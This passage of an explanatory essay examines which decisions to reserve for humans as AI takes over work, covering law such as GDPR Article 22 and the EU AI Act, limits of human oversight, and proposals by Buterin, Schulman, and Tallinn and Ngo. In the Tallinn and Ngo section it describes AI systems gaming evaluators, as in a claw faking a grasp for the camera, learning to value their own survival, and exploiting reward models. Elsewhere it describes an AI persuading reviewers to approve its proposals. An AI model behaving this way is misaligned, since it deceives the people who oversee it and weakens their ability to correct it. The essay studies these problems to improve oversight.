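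Neither condition requires a human to make the decision when the machine acts. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator. An autonomous weapon could in principle meet both conditions, while a soldier who approves every strike by reflex would not. Others in the weapons debate disagree and insist that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a standard for delegating grave decisions rather than a list of decisions to reserve for humans. They don't specify how reliable the tracking must be. They also leave open whose reasons count, so a system could meet both conditions and still serve a bad cause.

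### Four reasons and four lists

Defenders of reserved decisions give at least four reasons for them, often together. Each reason covers different decisions.

One reason to keep some decisions human is legitimacy. Whoever makes a decision should have the right to make it, and the people it binds should be able to challenge it. Berry reports that Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that people have no basis for disputing what a machine says when "no human is any longer responsible" for it. Moor separated the power to decide from the ability to decide. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the person who won the election has the power to. Moor's point was that people can delegate such power to computers too, but the distinction also supports keeping some decisions human, since being the most able candidate doesn't make anyone president. The legitimacy argument applies to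 laws, verdicts and taxes, but not to what a company does with its own files, however drastic.

The argument from responsibility is that someone must be able to answer for harm. According to Malik, people hold humans morally accountable, and not machines, because humans have the capacity for judgement. Moor adds that nobody can sue a computer. This argument covers any decision that may wrong or injure someone, even one that involves no public authority, such as setting a drug dose. But it may require only that someone answer for the decision, not that a person make it. In that case, software could set the dose if the hospital answered for its errors.

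Irreversibility is one reason given for keeping decisions human, including private ones. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "big decisions", which change the person who makes them and rule out another life that person could have had. One of Ji's examples is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs it leads to. A system can estimate the student's chance of being hired, but it can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that life. Ji therefore wants AI to strengthen people's capacity to make such choices rather than present them as settled. The argument is weaker where the goal is already fixed. If a patient simply wants to survive, the finality of an amputation makes a mistake worse, which is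 a reason to want the most accurate decider. Finality is then a reason to prefer a human only if people doubt the AI's measured error rate.

The remaining reason to keep some decisions human is to preserve people's power to change course. This applies to decisions that affect whether people can reverse other decisions, such as who may shut an AI down, what permissions it has, and whether enough staff still know how to do its work. The only decisions Moor reserved absolutely for humans were what people's basic goals and values are, and which come first. People want computers to work for human ends, and if a computer changed those ends, nobody would have a further standard by which to judge the change. Ji warns that an AI can also weaken people's capacity to form, contest and revise their ends, even when the formal choice stays with them.

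The table applies each reason strictly to five decisions.

| Decision | Legitimacy | Responsibility | Irreversibility | Power to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting next year's immigration quota | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amputating a patient's leg | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choosing a career | No | No | Yes | No |
| Letting an AI agent edit its own permissions | No | No | No | Yes |

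Some entries are open to argument, since an immigration quota, for instance, may seriously harm particular families. But people who want to reserve decisions for humans have to say which reason they are relying on, because a list based on legitimacy would let an agent edit its own permissions, and a list based on the power to change course would let a machine sentence defendants. Only the nuclear launch is on every list, which may help explain why rival governments have agreed about it.

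### How existing rules draw the line

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and included no means of verification. It was narrower than a 2022 commitment by Britain, France and the United States, which covered actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. The difference matters because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If an AI produces the report, the leader still decides, but relies on the AI's account of what is happening. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

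European data protection law covers much more ordinary decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical case. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In those cases the article provides something closer to a right of appeal than a guarantee that a human will make the decision, and it serves legitimacy most directly.

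The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could try to escape it by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that many risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, because the person who signs may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp it. European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender is the one that formally refuses the loan.

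Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. For most of these systems, the article doesn't require a human to make any particular decision. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and migration.

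The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Companies have begun to write similar rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that month that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. These provisions mainly protect people's power to change course. A model could follow all of them while making a hospital's or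 a bank's decisions, as long as people could still stop it. Whether AI companies also reserve decisions about their own research for humans depends on competition between them.

### Does a human in the decision protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He found that the policies lack empirical support, because the available evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight required of them. Restricting decisions that are "solely" automated gives only superficial protection, since an agency can comply by adding a person who changes little. Worse, that person's presence can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The paid testers in Anthropic's study also failed at oversight, approving most of the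 dangerous commands.

Green's finding is evidence against relying on people to oversee a machine's proposals. It is much weaker evidence against human decisions made without such a proposal, such as a jury's verdict reached before anyone has seen an algorithm's opinion. Rather than full automation, Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then submit the case for democratic review. Citizens and their representatives would then keep the decision about whether software may judge benefit claims, for example, instead of relying on an official to catch its mistakes.

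In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control. The operator then protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

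This is a serious problem for anyone who wants humans to keep decisions so that someone is responsible, because a signature on a form then only supplies somebody to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that responsibility requires knowledge, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming people who lacked these is unfair and may not stand up in court. Under the tracing condition, crash investigators would look beyond the pilots if the airline or the manufacturer had put them in a position they could not handle. But a company has an incentive to stop the search at the nearest employee, so this answer depends on courts and regulators being willing to continue it.

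### The cost of keeping a worse decider

Another objection is that a human who decides independently and carefully may still decide less well than the machine. Suppose a benefits office rules on 100,000 disability claims a year, and its officials get 10% wrong where an AI would get 6% wrong. Keeping the officials means 4,000 more wrong rulings every year, and anyone who defends this has to explain to those claimants what they gained from having a human decide.

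Moor raised this objection to three rules that sound reasonable. The first is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, the doctors' wishes would count for less. The second is that computers should never make decisions that humans make better, but people might accept slightly worse decisions to spare someone dangerous or mind-numbing work. The third is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor thought there would be a moral case for removing the override if computers drove more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over.

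The last example is only about a passenger who grabs the wheel. If passengers lost that power, the public could still withdraw the whole fleet. Someone who wants to keep the power to change course can therefore give up the passenger's override and insist on the public's.

Combining human and machine judgement can also make decisions worse. According to what philosophers call the track-record argument, if an authority is reliably more accurate than you, adjusting its answers to fit your own opinion will make them worse on average. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues against the conclusion that people should replace their own reasons with the AI's. He thinks people should defer to the AI unless the question lies outside the field in which people have validated it, it shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the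 AI probably did not consider. In those four situations, they should withhold or reconsider their deference. This is a good argument for keeping informed people involved, and Lange adds that involvement helps them retain their expertise. But the argument rests on accuracy, so it can't justify reserving a decision for humans when none of the four situations arises.

The defender's remaining option is to reduce the burden of reserving decisions for humans. Moor thought that reserving basic goals and values would restrict computers very little, because people seldom change them. He probably underestimated how often ordinary decisions settle priorities between values, as the decision to reopen schools did. Still, his approach suggests an arrangement for the benefits office. Elected politicians decide what counts as a disability and how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, the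 AI applies their criteria, and an official hears any appeal. If 5% of claimants appeal, officials rule on 5,000 cases instead of 100,000. However, no human reviews the cases of claimants who don't know they can appeal or are too ill to try.

The harm from reserving a type of decision for humans is roughly the number of decisions multiplied by the difference in error rates between humans and the AI, and by the harm of each error. Immigration quotas involve one decision a year, and nobody can measure the error rate. For disability claims the harm from reserving the decision is large, and it grows with each improvement in the AI.

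## The view that people should concentrate on a small core of critical decisions

Each type of decision reserved for humans takes up their time. Officials who rule on every disability claim have less time to check the software that pays pensions, even if a fault in that software would hurt more people. Because human attention is limited, some writers want people to concentrate on a small core of critical decisions.

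People have mostly controlled computers by giving them commands, but Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that nobody can command hundreds of agents that work around the clock. A person can only supervise them, choosing which agents to look at and when to intervene. Foster therefore treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention.

### The argument from attention

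The case for a critical core has five steps:

1. The number of decisions people can review properly is nearly fixed.
2. The number of decisions AI makes grows with the computing power available to run it.
3. If people spread their attention evenly over all of these decisions, each gets too little for anyone to find a mistake.
4. A small share of the decisions carries most of the potential harm.
5. So people can stay in control only by delegating most decisions and examining a few properly.

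An organisation can review more work by hiring, but it has to find and pay people who understand the work. MIT Sloan describes a working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which the researcher Catalini models the cost of automating work as falling steeply while the cost of having humans verify it has levelled off. Better tools help to some extent. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, recommends that agents turn raw machine logs into evidence people can read quickly. If this halved review time, reviewers could do twice as many reviews, but a company running ten times as many agents would still fall behind.

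More computing power increases the number of decisions because software is easy to copy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that running another copy of a trained model takes hardware and supporting software but no further training, whereas every new human expert has to be educated. They warn that the number of copies is a poor measure of what the copies achieve, since useful work also depends on local information and permissions. Reviewers still have to deal with the copies' decisions, however much the copies achieve.

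An organisation can also run fewer agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If requests exceed that load, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Under this rule, reviewers would never have to give each request less attention, but the organisation would lose some of the work its agents could do. The argument for a critical core therefore applies to organisations that won't accept this loss.

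Suppose such a company has 100 reviewers, who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Together they can complete 9,000 reviews a week. If the company's agents make 10 million decisions a week, people can properly review 0.09% of them, or about one in 1,100. If the reviewers divided their time equally among all the decisions, each decision would get about one second.

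Sending people more decisions than they can handle may be worse than sending them fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen because they were hard to judge. An AI guard scored the risk of each action and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which escalated 64% of all actions.

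The simulation used no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The best setting also depends on how many requests a reviewer can handle reliably. For a reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 requests, the best setting escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation is useful mainly for showing that a rule for escalating decisions must account for how many the reviewer has already seen.

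The third step of the argument leaves out random sampling. The company's reviewers could draw 9,000 decisions at random each week and spend 20 minutes on each. If the agents made a certain mistake in 1% of decisions, the reviewers would see about 90 examples in the first week. But if the agents made one disastrous decision a week, it would have a 0.09% chance of being in the sample, and the reviewers would wait about 21 years, on average, to see one. Random audits are a good way to find common faults, but people still need a critical core to deal with the rare decisions that could do great harm.

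### How much the core covers

How well a critical core protects people depends on how unequal the stakes of different decisions are. A decision's stakes are the harm it could do if it were wrong. One way to model them is with a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth. The share of decisions with stakes above x is then (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest stake and a is a number above 1. The closer a is to 1, the more unequal the stakes are.

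In this model, the top share p of decisions consists of those with stakes above m × p^(−1/a). Adding up their stakes and dividing by the total for all decisions gives:

share of the stakes carried by the top p = p^(1 − 1/a)

The top 20% of decisions account for 80% of the stakes when a = 1.16 (the "80/20 rule"), but only 45% when a = 2. The table applies the formula to the company, assuming that its 9,000 reviews go to the 9,000 decisions with the highest stakes.

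| | Very unequal stakes (a = 1.16) | Less unequal stakes (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes covered, at 10 million decisions a week | 38% | 3% |
| Stakes covered, at 100 million decisions a week | 28% | 1% |
| Reviewers needed to cover half the stakes, at 10 million | 730 | 28,000 |
| Reviewers needed to cover half the stakes, at 100 million | 7,300 | 280,000 |

If stakes are very unequal, reviewing the top decisions covers far more of the stakes than reviewing decisions at random, which would cover only about 0.09% with the same 9,000 reviews. Coverage falls slowly as the agents' work grows, from 38% to 28% when the number of decisions rises tenfold. With less unequal stakes, the company starts with 3% coverage and soon has almost none. Nobody seems to have measured the value of a for the decisions of AI agents, and it probably varies. An electricity grid may have a few decisions that could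 black out a region, while a service that translates product descriptions may have none with unusually high stakes.

These figures also assume perfect sorting. People don't have time to pick out the most important of 10 million decisions, so software has to do it. If the software found only a random half of the top 9,000 and filled the remaining places with ordinary decisions, coverage would fall from 38% to about 19%. Very unequal stakes also make each omission more serious. With a = 1.16, the formula puts about 11% of the week's stakes on a single decision.

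Even with perfect sorting and very unequal stakes, 62% of the stakes lie outside the core, so the company needs some other protection for the decisions it doesn't review. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. The essay's writer gave Claude Code blanket permission to run many commands, but the agent could reach only the folder it was working in, which protected the rest of the computer. Such strict limits are easier to impose on AI than on people, because a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task.

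Foster makes a similar proposal for actions that must never happen. It may be impossible to prove that an agent will never decide to take such an action, so engineers should put a small, trusted program between the agent and the outside world that blocks the action. They then have to verify only this program, not the whole agent.

Such limits also make a critical core more effective, because they reduce the stakes of the decisions outside it. Suppose restricted access, backups and spending caps cut the potential harm of every decision outside the top 9,000 by 90%. The same reviews would then cover 86% of the remaining stakes with a = 1.16, and 24% with a = 2. An organisation can therefore create some of the inequality in stakes that the argument relies on.

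People can also use a single review to cover more than one decision. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* suggests that agents study logs and accidents, draft lessons from them, and send a person only the drafts that are contested, pose a serious risk or exceed the agents' authority. An approved lesson guides later agents for as long as it remains valid. Three proposals for how people should direct AI differ in where people spend their attention: on judging a sample of cases, on approving the most consequential actions, or on setting the tasks.

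### Judging a sample

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* on his website in February 2025. He began with familiar complaints about democracy. A single vote rarely changes the result, so few voters think hard about it, and many copy the opinion of somebody influential. Buterin wanted people to answer far fewer questions and think much harder about each. They might supply only a few hundred bits of information, each the answer to a yes-or-no question. AI systems would treat these answers as their objective and make a very large number of other decisions to match them as closely as possible.

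If a single AI did this, whoever trained it would have some influence over every decision. Buterin instead proposed an open competition that any AI, or any team of people and AI, could enter. People working on Ethereum have used the idea to divide money among open-source software projects.

Suppose a funder wants to divide a budget among 5,000 projects according to how much each has contributed. Comparing every pair of projects would take about 12.5 million judgements. Under Buterin's approach, each competitor submits a list of what every project should get. A human jury then compares 300 randomly chosen pairs and decides which project in each pair deserves more credit and how much more. The funder follows the list that agrees best with the jury, or a blend of several lists. The competitors don't know in advance which pairs the jury will see, so their best strategy is to predict how it would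 judge every pair.

The jury checks a random sample rather than the most important cases, so, like an audit, this design catches common mistakes but can miss rare ones. A list that was badly wrong about one pair in ten would almost certainly lose, but one that was badly wrong about one pair in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of getting through 300 comparisons without the jury seeing the mistake. Missing a rare mistake hardly matters when the worst outcome is that a project receives too little money, but it would matter a great deal if the AI systems were controlling valves in a chemical plant.

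The essay also discusses futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Citizens vote on a measurable goal, such as a longer life expectancy, and traders bet on which policy would achieve it. The government adopts whichever policy the market favours. AI traders could run such markets for decisions too small to interest human traders. Citizens would choose the goal without judging any policy, but the results would depend on how well the measure captured what they wanted. For example, a government that aimed only for longer lives might ban motorcycles and mountain climbing.

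In a later post, reported in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin argued that limited attention is the core weakness of democratic systems and of organisations that govern themselves by online voting. He still rejected government by AI as dystopian and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". In another post, quoted by HODL FM, he wrote that the old ideal of verifying everything oneself had failed because people were never going to do the checking. He proposed tools that include language models running on the user's own computer. If such tools did the checking well, review capacity would no longer be nearly fixed. But the user would then have delegated the checking too, and would need a reason to trust the tool.

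### Approving consequential actions

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out a different design in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He expected AI eventually to outperform people at practically every job, which would create strong economic pressure to let it run companies, and perhaps armies and governments. He proposed training AI systems to limit their own autonomy. The AI would have to ask a human for approval before taking any consequential action.

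To approve an action, a person would have to understand the reason for it and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK". The AI might therefore need to teach them the background first and even quiz them. For example, an AI that wanted to move a hospital's blood tests to a cheaper laboratory might explain how the current contract works, how much the hospital would save and how long results would take. It might then ask the manager what would happen to emergency patients if the new laboratory closed for a day. A manager who couldn't answer would have to learn more before approving the change.

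Somebody also has to define which actions are consequential. Schulman suggested transactions above a certain value and actions that significantly affect a person, such as firing someone. He thought developers could start immediately, because the same rule would protect people from fraud. An AI assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website is harder for a criminal to exploit.

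Teaching and testing people takes longer than an ordinary review. If each approval took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the company's 100 reviewers could handle 3,000 decisions a week instead of 9,000. With very unequal stakes (a = 1.16), the share of the total stakes they covered would fall from 38% to 33%. With a = 2, it would fall from 3% to 1.7%. When stakes are very unequal, the company therefore loses little coverage by spending three times as long on a third as many decisions. It benefits overall if the longer review makes people even moderately better at catching mistakes.

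Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". He conceded that asking for approval slows everything down, so there would be heavy pressure to stop doing it. He thought a more serious flaw was that once regulators could require human approval, workers in every occupation would press them to require it for their own jobs. He gave the example of New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. AI would then be forbidden to do many things it could do well, and people would lose much of the benefit. This would also defeat the purpose of a critical core, because reviewers would spend their time on approvals that protect jobs rather than on the decisions that could do the most harm.

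How much human review delays a project depends on the kind of decision. Understanding AI points out that organisations already review many high-stakes proposals before carrying them out. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years, so a week of review would add little delay. Review can also improve the plan. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may notice a requirement missing from the instructions, or may know something from a private conversation that the AI was never told.

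This is a good answer for factories, clinical trials and new products. It doesn't help with decisions that lose their value if delayed, such as cutting off an attacker who has just entered a computer network. People would have to approve a policy for those decisions in advance. A reader of the essay also objected that human approval protects people only if the AI can't persuade them to approve whatever it proposes. The same worry applies to Schulman's quiz. If the AI writes both the lesson and the questions, a person can pass without learning what the AI left out.

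### Setting the task

In the book chapter *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a design in which people decide what the AI should work on (Tallinn and Ngo, 2022). They contrasted it with two other ways of using AI. An AI that works as a tool performs a fixed set of functions, which is too restrictive for a complex job like running a company. A fully autonomous AI pursues its own goals indefinitely, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

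Supervised delegation lies between these. The AI can plan and make decisions without further instructions while it carries out a task, but it has no lasting goals outside the tasks people give it. If asked to book a flight, it would compare fares, choose a seat and pay. It would not cancel an overpriced hotel room, even if the traveller would be glad of the saving, or step in to stop the traveller from making a series of bad choices.

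Tallinn and Ngo accept the loss of this extra help because a clear boundary makes it harder to slide into full autonomy. They also want the AI to follow what people intend rather than its own theory of what would be best for them. An AI that thought it knew people's interests better than they did might hide information from them or disobey them. They therefore warn against designing AI that acts when people have explicitly told it not to. But an AI may properly refuse an order to do something illegal or unethical.

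In this design, people concentrate on giving instructions and evaluating some of the results. Tallinn and Ngo want users to keep evaluating the AI after its release, so that developers can use their feedback to train later versions. Users might report that it misunderstood them, contradicted itself or acted without being asked. Developers would penalise it for exceeding its task even when the result was welcome. Judging whether the AI kept to its task is much easier than working out the long-term effects of its actions, so users can do it quickly and without much expertise. If many users each evaluate a few actions, developers can learn a lot about the AI's behaviour even though nobody has checked most of it.

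The proposal depends on training an AI to want only what its users ask for, and the chapter explains why this is difficult. Suppose developers train an AI to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps that would disable it. Avoiding the traps helps it carry out instructions, so it may learn to value its own survival. Its behaviour in training would look the same as if it valued only the instructions. Developers could sometimes tell it to walk into a trap and reward it for obeying, but in a complicated world they can't anticipate every unwanted goal of this kind.

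An AI may also learn to satisfy the people who evaluate it without doing the task. In one experiment, an evaluator rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Evaluating more actions from the same camera angle wouldn't have revealed this. Tallinn and Ngo expect this kind of deception to become harder to detect as AI systems learn more about human psychology.

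Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate people's evaluations and score billions of actions that no person has time to see. In the experiments that Tallinn and Ngo describe, this worked with surprisingly little human input, but when people stopped supplying it, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. Buterin's design could have the same problem. If competing AIs trained for long enough against the same few hundred human answers, they might learn to match the answers without acquiring the judgement behind them. To prevent this, the jury would have to keep judging new cases.

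The chapter also suggests having AI systems supervise one another. In a method called debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions and a person judges which is more convincing. The person can then concentrate on the points in dispute. This works only if the AIs can find the flaws in each other's arguments and the person can tell which criticisms are correct.

### What people keep in each design

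The table compares the designs by the decisions that people still make. The last column gives an example of harm that people might not catch.

| Design | What people keep | What AI decides | Harm that people might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Judgements on a sample of cases | All the other cases | A rare disaster outside the sample |
| Schulman | Approval of consequential actions | Every action below the threshold | Many small actions that add up |
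| Tallinn and Ngo | The tasks, and evaluations of some results | How to carry out each task | A bad result that looks good to the user |

All of these designs save attention, but each relies on some other human ability. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and limited attention and throughput is only one. The other four are that people's judgements are biased and change with the context, their values differ and conflict, they have limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that these limits have been studied surprisingly little, given how much the training and monitoring of AI depend on human judgement.

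Biased judgement is a particular danger when people judge only a sample of cases. UK AISI's research agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in the human judgements used for training. Jurors' unrelated mistakes partly cancel out as the number of judgements grows, but a bias they share does not. At the benefits office, an AI could learn from officials' rulings on a few hundred disability claims and decide the other 100,000. If the officials tended to disbelieve people with mental illnesses, the AI would learn to do the same across all the claims it decided.

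People who approve consequential actions rely more on expertise and on imagining alternatives. To judge a proposed change to the claims software, an official has to understand it and work out what would happen if the office refused it. Setting tasks takes the least time for each decision delegated, but people have to agree on what they want. One minister might tell the AI to prevent fraud, and another might tell it to make sure that nobody in need goes without money. The AI would treat many claimants differently depending on which instruction it followed.

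Voudouris and colleagues see the central challenge as amplifying human judgements so that they remain reliable as AI produces more behaviour than people can monitor and does work they can't evaluate unaided. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, similarly asks how to supervise increasingly strong agents with a weak or sparse human signal. Concentrating on a small core of critical decisions can strengthen the signal on those decisions by giving people more time to think. But more time doesn't by itself remove a shared bias or supply missing expertise, so an organisation also has to find out how good its reviewers' judgements are.

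*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends experiments to test this, such as planting an error to see whether the reviewer finds it, then repeating the test when the reviewer is tired or has more agents to watch. It also says designers should aim for the best use of human judgement rather than the fewest human actions. A company that sent its reviewers only five decisions a week would save a lot of time, but could still lose control if they approved all five without understanding them.

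People may also need practice on decisions outside the core. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly to preserve the skills they need for oversight. If the company's reviewers spent three of their 30 hours a week on ordinary decisions, they would have time to review 8,100 core decisions instead of 9,000. If the stakes were very unequal, the share they covered would fall only from 38% to about 37.5%.

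## The view that people cannot follow what they have delegated

Reviewers who never handle ordinary decisions may lose the ability to judge critical ones. Some writers think such problems defeat the idea of a critical core. People would still approve the most important decisions but would no longer understand them well enough to refuse, so the AI would in effect be deciding. This could happen because people lose skill, know less than the AI about the alternatives, or have too little reason to check. These problems have different remedies, and not all require people to delegate less.

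### Loss of skill and context

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls do the routine work and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The operators lose skill because they no longer do the routine work that prepared them for the hard parts of the job.

An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the plant may handle the controls like a novice. A fault also tends to require unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation. Knowledge fades without use too, and people don't learn it well in a classroom unless they also apply it and see the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former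 manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic controls doesn't have that time.

Someone reviewing an AI's proposal needs context too. If reviewers at the company whose agents make 10 million decisions a week need 20 minutes of background reading before each 20-minute review, they can complete 4,500 reviews a week instead of 9,000. If the stakes are spread very unequally across decisions, the share of the stakes they cover falls only from 38% to 35%. An organisation can therefore restore lost context with fairly little loss of coverage, as long as it gives reviewers time to read. Lost skill is harder to make up for, because extra reading does little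 for a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the mistake.

Fitts's group had already concluded that people make poor monitors, and Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

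Bainbridge argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" even for an operator who has lost no skill. Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it decides well. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. It is also unclear why the operator's judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

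People can sometimes follow what they have delegated, because some results are easier to check than to produce. A signaller may see that a timetable puts two trains on the same track at once, even if they couldn't draw up a better one. The argument that people cannot follow delegated work is strongest when the work is hard to check, such as a research strategy or a long-term budget.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent have to pursue their own goal while checking the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step. They cope by taking shortcuts. For example, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Newcomers may never develop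 the expertise that oversight requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI will lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out.

Poor oversight may also affect how the AI is trained. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but have not measured it. Some of their other evidence is preliminary, such as developers' own accounts of losing attention and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

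They propose six kinds of remedy. The table applies them to an official who approves changes to the benefits office's claims software.

| Kind of remedy | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The official records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together, after software has checked everything that needs no judgement |
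| Behavioural monitoring | The office plants known errors and records whether the official catches them |
| Training and exercises | The official regularly assesses claims without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Officials take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody who benefits from a change approves it |

Some of these safeguards, including breaks, planted errors and separate roles, work even if the official's judgement has already weakened. But managers could use the records from monitoring to rate employees, who would then have a reason to game the measurements.

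One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think AI is improving too quickly for people to keep adapting.

People could preserve their skills by regularly making some ordinary decisions themselves, which would take little attention away from the critical ones. Loss of skill therefore doesn't by itself show that people should delegate much less. But practice can only preserve skills that people already have, so it won't help them judge work that nobody could do without AI.

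### Loss of information

Even a skilled and attentive person may approve a proposal because the proposer knows more about the alternatives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem in firms. A principal has formal authority to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them and recommends one. The principal could be a health minister deciding where to build a hospital, and the agent could be an AI that compares the sites. At least one site would be a serious mistake, and the sites all look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them.

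The minister learns the value of every site with probability E, and the AI does so with probability e. If the minister knows the values, she picks the site she prefers, whatever the AI recommends. If only the AI knows them, it recommends the site that best suits its own aims. The minister accepts, because otherwise she would have to build nothing or choose blindly and risk something worse. If neither knows the values, nothing gets built. The AI therefore has real authority, meaning that it effectively decides, with probability:

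(1 − E) × e

Suppose the minister's preferred site is worth B to her. The AI's preferred site is worth a fraction α of that on average, so α measures how closely their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect:

(E × B) + ((1 − E) × e × α × B)

The table shows what happens as the minister learns less, if the AI has a 90% chance of knowing the values (e = 0.9). The last three columns give her expected gain as a percentage of B.

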